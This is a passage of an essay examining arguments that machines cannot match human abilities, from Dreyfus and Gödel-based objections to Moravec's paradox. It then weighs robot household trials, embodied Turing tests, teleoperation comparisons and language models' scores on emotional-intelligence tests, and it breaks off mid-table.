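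This premise is better, but Denning's conclusion doesn't follow from it, because people record a great deal that they can't state. English speakers write "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball". Few could state the rule for ordering adjectives, but their sentences follow it, and language models trained on those sentences follow it too. A violinist can't describe the movement of the bow, but a camera and a few sensors can record it. Denning's main historical example is Cyc, a project that collected 25 million common-sense facts over 40 years without producing expert performance. This is good evidence against teaching machines through stated facts, but it isn't evidence against teaching them by example.

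He argues that the context of any remark is "endless and fractal", because the remark rests on earlier conversations, which rest on earlier ones still. He concludes that a machine can't tell whether somebody is being sarcastic. But people recognise sarcasm without tracing the conversation back indefinitely. They use tone of voice, a raised eyebrow and what they know about the speaker. Some of these clues may be missing from a machine's data. For example, if nobody recorded that a patient's sister left the ward in tears an hour ago, a machine that wasn't there won't have that information, but neither will a nurse who has just come on shift.

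In his answer about the body, Denning says that even a robot that could imitate a skilled violinist could not grasp how the musician feels while playing or how the audience feels while listening, because it has no biological body. That may be true, but by granting the imitation for the sake of argument, he has moved from a performance claim to a participation claim. To return to performance, he would have to show that a player without such feelings plays worse. His prediction that neural networks will form tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read doesn't show a limit on performance either. If he is right, machines can have tacit knowledge, and they differ from us in which tacit knowledge they have.

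Some of Dreyfus's successors make this move openly. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that modern networks seem to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified, but argues that a language model performing a task calculates which words are relevant to each other, whereas a person would care. Sharkey's *Dreyfus on AI* criticizes Dreyfus for being too receptive to neural networks and too little interested in consciousness. Both arguments concern how a machine works or what kind of thing it is, so even if both are right, a machine could still do every job on the ward well.

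### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms and rules is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer could check its proofs, then it can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical sentences. For such a system S, he showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect means "S does not prove G". If S is consistent, then S doesn't prove G, so G is true. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to argue that the mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books.

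1. Any machine that proves mathematical theorems is equivalent to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine it is.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared, that the mathematician may not be able to see that G is true. The mathematician can see that G is true *if S is consistent*, but S can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that S is consistent. This may be possible for a simple system, but the argument concerns a system that matches everything the mathematician can do, and its rules might fill a library.

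Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Nobody has shown that people can prove theirs, and they can be wrong about it. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Penrose replied that mathematicians can at least know that their most careful methods lead only to truths. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, even without assuming that the mind is a machine. Turing had already objected in 1950 that although mathematicians had proved limits for every particular machine, people had only asserted that the human intellect has none of this sort.

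### Uses that no list could contain

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022) argue from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They start from affordances, a psychologist's term for what things let an agent do. One of Kauffman's favourite examples is a screwdriver, which turns screws but also opens paint tins, wedges doors and, tied to a pole, might spear a fish. Its possible uses depend on what else is available and what somebody wants, and nobody can deduce the next use from the ones already known.

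1. People and other organisms find new uses for things, in pursuit of their own goals.
2. Nobody could list all these uses in advance or write a rule that generates them.
3. An algorithm can work only within a set of possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. So no algorithm can find new uses in the way that organisms do.

The claim about algorithms is true in one sense, but not in a sense that prevents a machine from finding new uses for objects. A language model can produce only strings made from a fixed vocabulary, but those strings include a description of every use for a screwdriver that anybody will ever describe in words. A robot arm can make only the movements its joints allow, but these include many that its designers never thought of. Defining a space of possibilities is much easier than knowing what is in it, so the machine still needs some way to find the good ones,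 for example by predicting whether a screwdriver's steel shaft is thick enough to hold a heavy door.

Psychologists can test this ability by asking people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) gave this test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, while the best human answers were as good or better. The models had probably read about many odd uses for a rope, which weakens this evidence. A test with unfamiliar objects, in which a robot tried out its ideas, would be stronger. But chatbots clearly aren't confined to a list that a programmer wrote.

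Roli and colleagues have a better point about goals. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things can be useful or harmful to it, whereas a machine gets its goals from engineers or users. This difference may matter a good deal to whether a machine is fully an agent, but it matters less to whether the machine can find new uses for objects. A nurse who props up a patient's arm with a rolled towel is serving the patient's goal, and the towel works as well as it would if the goal were the nurse's own. The argument also concerns algorithms, so it would not exclude an artificial system that maintained itself as organisms do.

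### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues accept that the mind may be a kind of computation. But they argue that engineers could not produce anything like it by training on human data, because the training would take too long even with ideal data and a free choice of learning method.

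Their model contains situations, *s*, whose descriptions have a length of up to *n*. For each situation, only some behaviours, B(s), out of all possible behaviours, B, count as human-like. The engineer can draw as many examples of situations and human-like behaviour as she has time for. She must then find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than random guessing:

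probability that A(s) is in B(s) ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the chance that a random behaviour would happen to be human-like. The second, ε(n), is a small margin, which may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too quickly. The argument then runs:

1. To create a human-like system by learning from data, engineers must solve this problem.
2. Any method that solved it in a feasible time could be turned into a fast method for every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.
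3. No such fast method exists.
4. So engineers cannot create a human-like system by learning from data in a feasible time.

"Feasible" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The second step is the theorem, which Van Rooij and colleagues prove by showing that a solution to their problem would also solve another problem known to be hard. That problem is to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data on which no short program does better than chance. The third step is unproved, but nearly all computer scientists believe it.

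Critics have concentrated on the first step, which links the mathematics to people. The theorem rules out a method that works for *every* possible distribution of situations and behaviours, including highly irregular ones, but engineers only need a method that works for the human distribution. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about that distribution. He says that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for how each learning system finds some patterns easier to learn than others.

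Solving one actual case of a problem can be far easier than solving every possible case. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is as hard as any problem in NP, yet by 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 stops. They could do so because that case, like most that arise in practice, was far from the worst possible.

The objection is stronger because Van Rooij and colleagues require performance only slightly better than chance, and language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Either human writing is not one of the hard distributions, or predicting it doesn't count as human-like behaviour. Defenders could reasonably choose the second answer, since human behaviour covers far more than text, but they would then need evidence that the rest is hard to learn, and the theorem isn't evidence of that. Children learn to behave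 like people in a few years. If they can do this because evolution gave them a head start, engineers can try to give machines one too.

### Induction from past failures

In 1950, Turing collected things that people said a machine would never do. The list included being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He noted that people usually gave no reasons, and guessed at the reasoning behind their confidence:

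1. Every machine so far has been unable to do X.
2. What has been true of all machines so far will be true of later ones.
3. So no machine will ever do X.

Turing replied that people were generalizing from too narrow a sample of machines. Most of the machines they had seen were built for a single purpose, and until shortly before he wrote, few could store even a thousand digits. By the same reasoning, he said, English children might decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also addressed some items individually. He argued that a machine could make mistakes if it drew conclusions by induction from experience. He thought it would be idiotic to try to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but admitted that this inability might make friendship between people and machines harder.

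Fifteen years later, Dreyfus had a better sample. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In October 1960, a chess program by Simon and his colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Another researcher predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation with little success. Dreyfus saw the same pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty everywhere. *AI prediction case study 2* credits him with correctly predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade, although he was a philosopher with no background in the field.

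So induction from failure served Dreyfus well as a guide to the next few years. As a guide to what is possible it did badly. A chess program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967. These are some of the best-known predictions and what became of them:

| Task | What people said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Good play needs human abilities that nobody can program (Dreyfus, 1965) | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
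| Go | A computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people (the astrophysicist Piet Hut, 1997) | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016 |
| Winograd schemas | Computers will need common sense to solve them (the designers, 2012) | Language models got about 90 per cent right by 2019 |
| Driving | Computers will never do it (Dreyfus and Collins) | Self-driving cars carry passengers through city traffic |

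These failures are weak evidence that all predictions of this sort will fail, because the sample is poor. People remember the predictions that failed most spectacularly, and most of these tasks were easy to score. The table is a good reason to doubt anyone who says "never" about a task with clear scoring and plenty of examples to learn from, but it gives much less guidance about tasks that have neither.

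Another response is that the tests were poor. Two of the original designers of the Winograd schemas came to agree that this was true of theirs. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues accept that machines had solved the problems, but not that they had acquired common sense. Many of the questions could be answered from the words that tend to occur together. Similarly, a leading Go program's wins against ordinary opponents had suggested a more general grasp of the game than it had. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat it in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered. Pelrine slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones, which most human players would have noticed.

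Critics can overuse this response by declaring each test poor as soon as a machine passes it. To avoid that, they would have to say beforehand what else someone who passes should be able to do, and then check whether the machine can do it. The designers of the Winograd schemas partly did this by saying that the schemas tested common sense in general. Dreyfus's mistake about chess was different, because he was wrong about what good chess requires, and a harder chess test would not have made his claim true.

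The sample is also narrow because three of the four successes in the table needed no body. Those three are poor evidence, either way, about whether a robot could hand a patient a full cup. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev point out in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* that the Turing test and the Winograd schemas use only words, with no physical contact with the world. Turing proposed starting with games, languages and codes, and left activities such as sport and eating for the distant future. Dreyfus noticed the result in *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*: computers did best at the "higher" functions that were supposed to be uniquely human, and worst at those people share with animals. Machines have since become good at one of his examples, pattern recognition.

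## Bodily competence

Bodily competence is the ability to get physical results by sensing and moving in surroundings that vary. For example, a nurse carrying a full cup of tea to a patient has to keep it level while stepping round the drip stand, and let go only once the patient has a firm hold.

Such results depend on strength, actuators (muscles or motors, and the limbs they move), sensors such as eyes and fingertips, and control, which means using what the sensors detect to choose the next movement. Only control is a serious candidate for a type of intelligence. A forklift's greater strength, for example, doesn't make it more intelligent than a nurse.

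Ian Waterman's case shows that a person who loses bodily sensation can regain much of his competence by controlling his body in a new way. When he was 19, an illness destroyed the nerves that let him feel, from the neck down, where his limbs were and what they were touching. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't even sit up. He slowly learned to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement, and if the lights went out, he fell. A robot that drops the cup may likewise have weak fingers, poor eyes or bad control, and we can't tell which from the drop alone.

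### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Dreyfus had noticed much the same pattern, which people now call Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution:

1. The longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the more refined the machinery behind it, and the harder that machinery is to reproduce.
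2. Perception and movement have been evolving for up to a billion years, and abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.
3. The oldest skills run without conscious effort, so they feel easy.
4. So engineers should expect trouble with skills that feel easy, while some skills that feel hard may turn out to be simple.

The third step is a good explanation of why early researchers were so surprised. People don't notice how they see a cup or keep their balance, so they underestimate how much is involved.

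The first step is weaker. Evolution refined these skills for animals made of nerve and muscle, and engineers can sometimes take a shorter route, as they did when satellite navigation matched the homing pigeon. A skill's age is also a poor guide to whether robots have acquired it. Walking is vastly older than folding towels, but robots learned to walk well first. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, trained its lowest-level movement controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Stiff legs on a hard floor are fairly easy to simulate, and virtual falls don't damage the robot, but cloth is much harder. Moravec's defenders could reply that folding a towel relies on hands and eyes that are very old. But people also do algebra with an old brain, so by that reasoning a skill's age would predict very little.

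The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox describes a real pattern. He thinks it reflects which tasks AI researchers find worth working on. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the tasks that come to mind are those where the two differ.

Another explanation is that few recordings of physical skill exist. The internet contains enormous amounts of text and many photographs, but hardly any records of how hard fingers press or how a wrist corrects a slipping cup. If this shortage is the main reason for the gap, the gap should shrink as engineers collect such records, whereas more data should help much less if Moravec is right about evolution.

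### Whether thinking needs a body

Mia Keinanen, a former professional dancer who took a doctorate under Gardner, goes further in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence* (2025), asking whether Gardner's other intelligences could exist at all without the kinesthetic one. Philosophers and psychologists have made several claims of this kind under the name of embodiment, some much stronger than others.

| Thesis | What it implies for a language model | What it implies for a robot |
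|---|---|---|
| The body supplies data | It lacks whatever nobody has recorded, but recordings can fill the gap | It can collect the data itself |
| The body shapes concepts | It gets human concepts second-hand, through people's words | It may form concepts that suit its own body and differ from ours |
| The body is part of the thinking | It cannot think in that way, though it may reach the same answer by another route | It can think in that way if its body does a similar share of the work |

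The claim about data is clearly true to some extent, since most of what people know about the weight of a full cup comes from lifting cups. It's less clear how much a learner misses without that experience. The OECD's 2021 chapter *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* left open whether any amount of text could make up for the lack of contact with the world.

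People born blind are a useful test because they have always lacked one large source of data. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 of them to sort and compare animals by appearance. Their answers agreed substantially with those of sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour, which was surprising because sighted people find colour the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants had apparently inferred much of the rest from what they knew about kinds of animals and where they live. So a learner can infer a good deal that it has never perceived, though some of what it misses may be surprising. A language model has even less sensory information than a blind person, who can still touch animals, but it could make the same kind of inference.

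The second thesis is that people understand abstract matters through bodily ones. They "grasp" an idea, and prices "go up", supposedly because a pile gets higher as it grows. A strong version holds that understanding somebody else's movement involves silently rehearsing it with one's own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in 2016 with five people born with missing or very short arms. They had never made an ordinary reaching movement, but they recognised, predicted and remembered other people's hand actions as well as anyone else did. This is strong evidence against the rehearsal theory, at least for hand actions. It is compatible with the weaker idea that human bodies influenced the words and concepts that everyone now inherits, and language models inherit those words too.

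Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, provide a test of the still broader claim that human reasoning can't develop normally without skilled movement. The most severely affected never sit up unaided, let alone crawl or handle things. When Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease in 2002, their average intelligence was normal. Ordinary human reasoning can therefore develop without skilled movement. But these children see, hear, feel touch and get hungry, and their brains evolved in ancestors who moved, so the results don't show that the same reasoning could develop without a body.

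A fielder catching a ball illustrates the third thesis. The fielder watches the ball and runs so that it seems to rise at a steady speed, which replaces most of the calculation needed to predict where it will land. If the ball seems to speed up, it will land behind the fielder, who then backs up. If it seems to slow down, the fielder runs in. A robot could use the same method, or it could calculate the landing point from camera images and go straight there. The thesis is convincing as a description of how people catch, but to establish a limit on machines it would need a result that can be reached only with the help of a body.

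Keinanen suggests that there may be "deeper truths" that neither language nor mathematics expresses, but doesn't describe a task that depends on one. The essay also appeals to Moravec's paradox, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion, because if machines are good at mathematics and clumsy at handling cups, then mathematical ability can exist without kinesthetic ability. Keinanen's claim that no human mind thinks without a body is better supported, but it only concerns humans.

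None of the three theses excludes robots. They have bodies, and the question is how well they use them.

### What robots could do by late 2026

A robot can now be almost perfectly reliable at a task it has practised, in a familiar setting. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight tasks, including folding towels and boxes, pouring, unscrewing a nut and loading an orange juicer. A person first guided the robot through an average of about 115 demonstrations per task, which it learned to imitate. The robot then practised by itself, first in batches, with engineers updating the controller between them, and finally with continual updates. With imitation alone, success rates averaged 45 or 68 per cent, depending on the kind of camera data. After practice, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 trials. One also made juice for customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours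 without a failure.

Performance fell when the engineers changed the task. The towel robot scored 80 per cent with a towel of a new shape. The pouring robot coped well when water replaced nuts, scoring 90 per cent, but it fell to 60 per cent with a container of a different shape, even after some retraining. A person who can pour into one jug can generally pour into another. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, likewise describes doing a simple task in a new setting as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

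In September 2026, Figure tested its robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without any new training, as its founder, Brett Adcock (2026), announced. The robots, which ran a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They completed 237 of 420 trials (56 per cent) under blind evaluation, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task. It got no credit for part of a job, and failed if a person stepped in even once for safety. The robots had learned the three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new to them. This may be partly why others in the industry say the model doesn't really generalise, a dispute covered in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Making an unfamiliar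 bed in an unfamiliar room is still a real form of generalisation, and robots were very poor at it until recently, but the test doesn't show that a robot can do any chore in a strange house.

Figure also tested a second model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without the earlier stage in which Helix 2.5 learned from a very large collection of recorded human behaviour. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives the second model's success rate as 9 per cent. The increase from 9 per cent to Helix 2.5's 56 per cent is what one would expect if a shortage of recordings causes much of Moravec's paradox, but it doesn't show how much additional recordings would improve the robots.

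They were also slow, at least with cloth. In Figure's video, one robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half, and when it failed to pick up the last object, it tried again from another angle. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that folding four towels took it more than five minutes, or more than 75 seconds each. People folding a small towel by hand in a different experiment needed about 22 seconds.

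Other results from 2026 are similarly uneven. The best model reported in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) completed 57 per cent of the household tasks in *RoboCasa365*, a benchmark set in simulated kitchens. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers ten tasks that other laboratories can cheaply set up with a real robot arm. One model put bread on a plate in 12 of 15 trials but succeeded in only about 30 per cent of trials overall. It scored 20 per cent or less on all four tasks that involved a number, and it never added pepper the requested number of times. These failures may have more to do with keeping count than with handling objects, so a low score on a test of bodily skill can reflect a different weakness.

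Companies have nevertheless started putting robots into homes. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a wheeled robot in a model apartment in Wuhan fetched bread, heated chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes, and that the first 100 robots of this kind had gone into household testing. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can provide a house-cleaning service. These are signs of commercial confidence, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the robots fail.

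Athletic competitions are even less informative about control. The winner of Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025 took about two hours and 40 minutes, and its team changed its batteries along the way. A lighter robot with better motors and a bigger battery could cut that time without being better at handing over a cup. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) proposes laundry as the real test. This is sensible because laundry takes little strength and is different every time.

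Robots in late 2026 can thus match people on some practised tasks but fall well short of them across a varied sample of tasks. This gap is shrinking. In 2021 the OECD chapter judged that computer vision and manipulation were not comparable to those of humans, or even of many animals. That judgement would now be wrong about vision and many kinds of handling, but it still holds for a robot asked to do any chore that comes up in an unfamiliar kitchen.

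### Turing tests for bodies

Besides scoring chores, researchers can compare robots with people by asking whether anyone can tell them apart. The most demanding such test is the Total Turing Test, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed around 1990. Turing's test uses only words, and Harnad thought that words mean nothing to a system unless it can connect them with the things they stand for. His test therefore requires a candidate to do everything a person can do with objects and other people, as well as converse. The candidate's abilities must remain indistinguishable from a person's for as long as anyone cares to check, for a lifetime if necessary.

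Nobody has run this test in full, and it has no set tasks or pass mark. It works better as a statement of what full equality would involve than as a measuring instrument, because it would not distinguish a robot that failed through a jerky elbow from one that failed through a lapse of common sense.

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes an easier starting point called the embodied Turing test. A robotic or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. The reasoning is close to Moravec's. People share most of their perceptual and motor abilities with animals, and a conversation doesn't test those abilities.

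In 2010, Amir Karniel, Guy Avraham and colleagues tested only one gesture, the handshake. The judge holds a handle that can push back, and feels through it the movements of a partner who may be a person or a program. The judge then says which movements felt more natural, according to *Hybrid Life* (2022). Because the person and the program both act through the same handle, the judge can't identify the partner by the feel of skin or the sound of a motor.

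*Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021) reviews several versions of the test. In the simplest, the judge compares a purely human handshake with a purely artificial one. In another, the experimenters add random noise to the human handshake until it seems no more human than the program's. The more noise they have to add, the worse the program has done, so a program can get a grade instead of just passing or failing.

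In 2012, Avraham and colleagues used the noise version to compare three programs. One imitated features of human muscles and reflexes. Another used a simple statistical method to learn how a person's movements depend on the current forces and positions. The third, called tit-for-tat, recorded the judge's movement at the beginning and played it back. Tit-for-tat did about as well as the learning program, and both did much better than the one modelled on biology. This is a problem for a test of "motor intelligence", because a program can do well by copying the judge. People may also copy each other a lot in real handshakes, but a program that only copies would be useless for any movement the judge hadn't just made.

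Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska (2022) tested something simpler still, the timing of a button press. Each participant sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and the two took turns responding to signals on a screen. Sometimes a person in another room controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did, with delays that varied over about the same range as a person's. When the program was in control, participants couldn't reliably tell. iCub passed a nonverbal Turing test, though on a very small piece of behaviour. But seeming human is different from being competent, because people's reaction times vary partly when their attention wanders, and copying that variation doesn't make a machine better at the task.

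The design is more valuable than the result because the same arm pressed the same button in both conditions, so nothing about iCub's body could indicate which condition was running.

### A person at the robot's controls

The same idea can separate control from hardware in a test of skill. If a robot fails to fold a towel but a person operating it remotely succeeds, then the robot's motors and fingers were good enough, and the fault lies in how the robot controlled them. A full comparison has three conditions: a person using their own hands, a person operating the robot remotely, and the robot acting alone. The difference between the first two shows how much performance is lost to the robot's body and the remote link. The difference between the last two is relevant to judging the robot's control.

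People can perform much worse through a robot than with their own hands. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), three experienced operators did ten household tasks, with 40 trials per task by hand and 40 through a pair of robot arms and a virtual-reality headset. They succeeded in 397 of 400 trials by hand and 309 of 400 through the robot. Folding a towel took 22 seconds by hand and 234 through the robot, and picking up and uncapping a pen took 7 seconds by hand and 52 through the robot. The same people did both, so a test that compared an artificial agent using these arms with a person using their hands would wrongly count a large difference in hardware as a difference in intelligence.

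Better equipment reduces how much performance people lose when working through a robot. With control arms that gently pushed back when a movement looked likely to fail, success through the robot rose to 394 of 400, though the towel still took 157 seconds. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports that an expert using another robot took only 28 per cent longer on a simple tabletop task than by hand.

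Several groups have published results for a person and a machine controlling the same robot. In *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026), a small arm put toy ducks on a plate. In *Teleopit* (2026), a humanoid put a bottle in a box. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a five-fingered hand, and Lei and colleagues had an arm push a T-shaped block into position.

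| Task | Person operating remotely | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ducks onto a plate (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 of 10, in 28 seconds | 5 of 10, in 60 seconds |
| Bottle into a box (*Teleopit*) | 96 of 100 | 18 of 20 and 19 of 20, with two different models |
| Light bulb (Li and colleagues) | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15, on a shorter task |
| Hammer (Li and colleagues) | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15, on a shorter task |
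| Brush (Li and colleagues) | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15, on a shorter task |
| Pushing a block, successes in equal time (Lei and colleagues) | 17 by an expert, 13 by a beginner | 20 |

The duck experiment is the clearest case of a shortfall in control. Zhang and colleagues deliberately delayed and dropped commands on the remote link, at times dropping all of them for several seconds, and the person still succeeded every time, so the arm was plainly capable of the task. With only ten trials, however, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. The model was also fairly small and the arm cheap, so the result is weak evidence about the best robots.

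On the bottle task, by contrast, there is no clear difference between person and machine, and on the block task the machine did better than the expert whose demonstrations it had learned from. This doesn't show that the machine controls movement better than a person does, because the expert was working through a link that slows people down and dulls their sense of touch. The expert might have beaten the robot easily by hand. In general, a robot that loses to a remote operator has faulty control or lacks information that the operator had, but a robot that wins may do so because of the link.

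The results for the five-fingered hand are harder to interpret because the human operator and the robot had different information. When a person operated the hand, a motion-capture system tracked the object's exact position, but the robot alone had only ordinary cameras. Most of its failures with the brush came at the first step, picking it up, which Li and colleagues attribute to the thin handle being hard to see on camera. If so, the sensors were at fault, and a fair comparison would give the person and the robot the same view.

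Their experiment also shows that the skill of "a person operating the robot" may come partly from a machine. When the hand simply copied the movements of the operator's fingers, people completed 6 of 105 trials across seven tasks. They completed 79 when a learned controller handled the details of contact. The operator showed where the fingers and the object should go, and the controller worked out how to get them there. In turning a screwdriver between the fingers, then, the controller supplied much of the skill while the person mainly set the goal. A study that used the higher figure as its human baseline would be partly measuring the controller's skill.

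Experiments in which a person and a robot share control show more precisely what the person adds. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a third arrangement let the robot work alone most of the time, but passed control to a person when the robot seemed stuck and back to the robot when the link was bad. The person had control 27 per cent of the time, and success rose from 5 trials in 10 to 9. *SAPS* (2026) reports a similar effect on three tabletop tasks, where the better method of blending a person's commands with a model's reached 98 per cent success. The model could often make the right movement but had difficulty with particular layouts, and small human corrections let it recover. The main thing the robots in these experiments could not do was recover when something unexpected happened. The robots that Lei and colleagues trained had practised recovering, and they kept going in 96 per cent of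 trials while people pulled at the towel or pushed the box.

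## Emotional competence

Emotional competence is the ability to work out what people feel and why, and to deal well with those feelings, including one's own. A robot that could hand a patient a full cup without spilling it might still fail to notice that the patient's hand was shaking from fear. Language models now score well above the average person on several tests of this ability. How much we can conclude from those scores depends on how the tests work.

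### Four abilities and how to test them

Peter Salovey and John Mayer's theory, usually called the ability model, treats emotional intelligence as skill at solving problems about emotions and leaves out traits such as optimism. It covers four abilities. Brackett and Salovey (2006), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovery-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)*, describe tasks for each of them:

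- *Perceiving emotion.* The test-taker looks at a photograph of a face and rates, on a five-point scale, how much of an emotion such as sadness it expresses.
- *Using emotion in thinking.* The test-taker imagines feeling ashamed and rates how similar the feeling is to "cold", "blue" and "sweet".
- *Understanding emotion.* The test-taker chooses a word to complete "Acceptance, joy, and warmth often combine to form…".
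- *Managing emotion.* The test-taker reads a short story about somebody and rates how well various actions would deal with the emotions in it.

Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) revised their test in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, adding short videos of faces and outline sketches of people's posture, and renaming the second ability "connecting emotions". They now regard emotional intelligence as one of the broad abilities in CHC theory, and estimate its correlation with the others at about 0.60 after correcting for measurement error. Squaring that figure gives 0.36, so emotional intelligence shares roughly a third of its variation with any other broad ability, which makes it a partly separate type by the factor criterion.

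### Deciding which answers are right

A sum has a right answer whatever people think of it, but it is much less obvious what makes "moderately sad" the right answer about a face. The original test used consensus scoring, which takes the answer key from other people's answers. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell) gives the example of a face that 5 per cent of the norm group call happy, 60 per cent sad, 20 per cent scared and 15 per cent angry. Under proportion scoring, "sad" earns 0.60 points and "scared" earns 0.20. Under mode scoring, "sad" earns one point and every other answer earns nothing.

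Expert scoring works the same way but takes the percentages from specialists. For the MSCEIT, these were 21 members of a society for research on emotion. Brackett and Salovey report that scores from the two keys correlated at 0.91 among more than 5,000 test-takers. This could be because the public is good at reading emotions or because the experts share the public's habits of interpretation.

Barchard and Russell show that mode scoring tends to mark down any smaller group whose most common answer differs from the majority's, even if its members are experts. If an experienced nurse sees fear in a face that most people call sad, the nurse gets no points, even if the person in the photograph was afraid.

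Consensus scoring also suits language models. A model learns to predict what people write, so the popular answer to a question is often the one it is most likely to produce. Some arithmetic on the face example shows how much this could help. Somebody who answers as the norm group does, saying "happy" 5 per cent of the time and so on, earns on average

0.05² + 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.425 points.

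A system that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.60. It would beat the average person on nearly every item where people disagree, without knowing anything about emotions that the crowd doesn't.

For the revised test, Mayer and colleagues dropped this method. Eight psychologists received manuals summarising the relevant research, compared their answers, discussed disagreements and removed items with no clear answer. This is closer to how other intelligence tests work. It removes the automatic reward for agreeing with the majority, though a language model's training data probably include much of the research in those manuals.

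An early result suggests that repeating what most people say doesn't earn a model high scores on every kind of question. Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4 the Russian version of the original test three times, without the picture items. On a scale where the human average is 100, it scored 117 to 128 for understanding emotions and 103 to 110 for managing them, but only 85 to 88 for using them. This may be because people write a great deal about why somebody is ashamed and very little about whether shame is cold or sweet. But GPT-4 is an old model, and its answers to 40 per cent of the questions about using emotions changed between attempts, so the result is weak evidence about what models can do now.

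### Language models as test-takers and test-writers

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) is the most thorough comparison between people and models on written tests. The researchers gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, ten times each, in December 2024 and January 2025. They took people's scores from the tests' original validation studies, which had samples of 112 to 200 people, many of them students.

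| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
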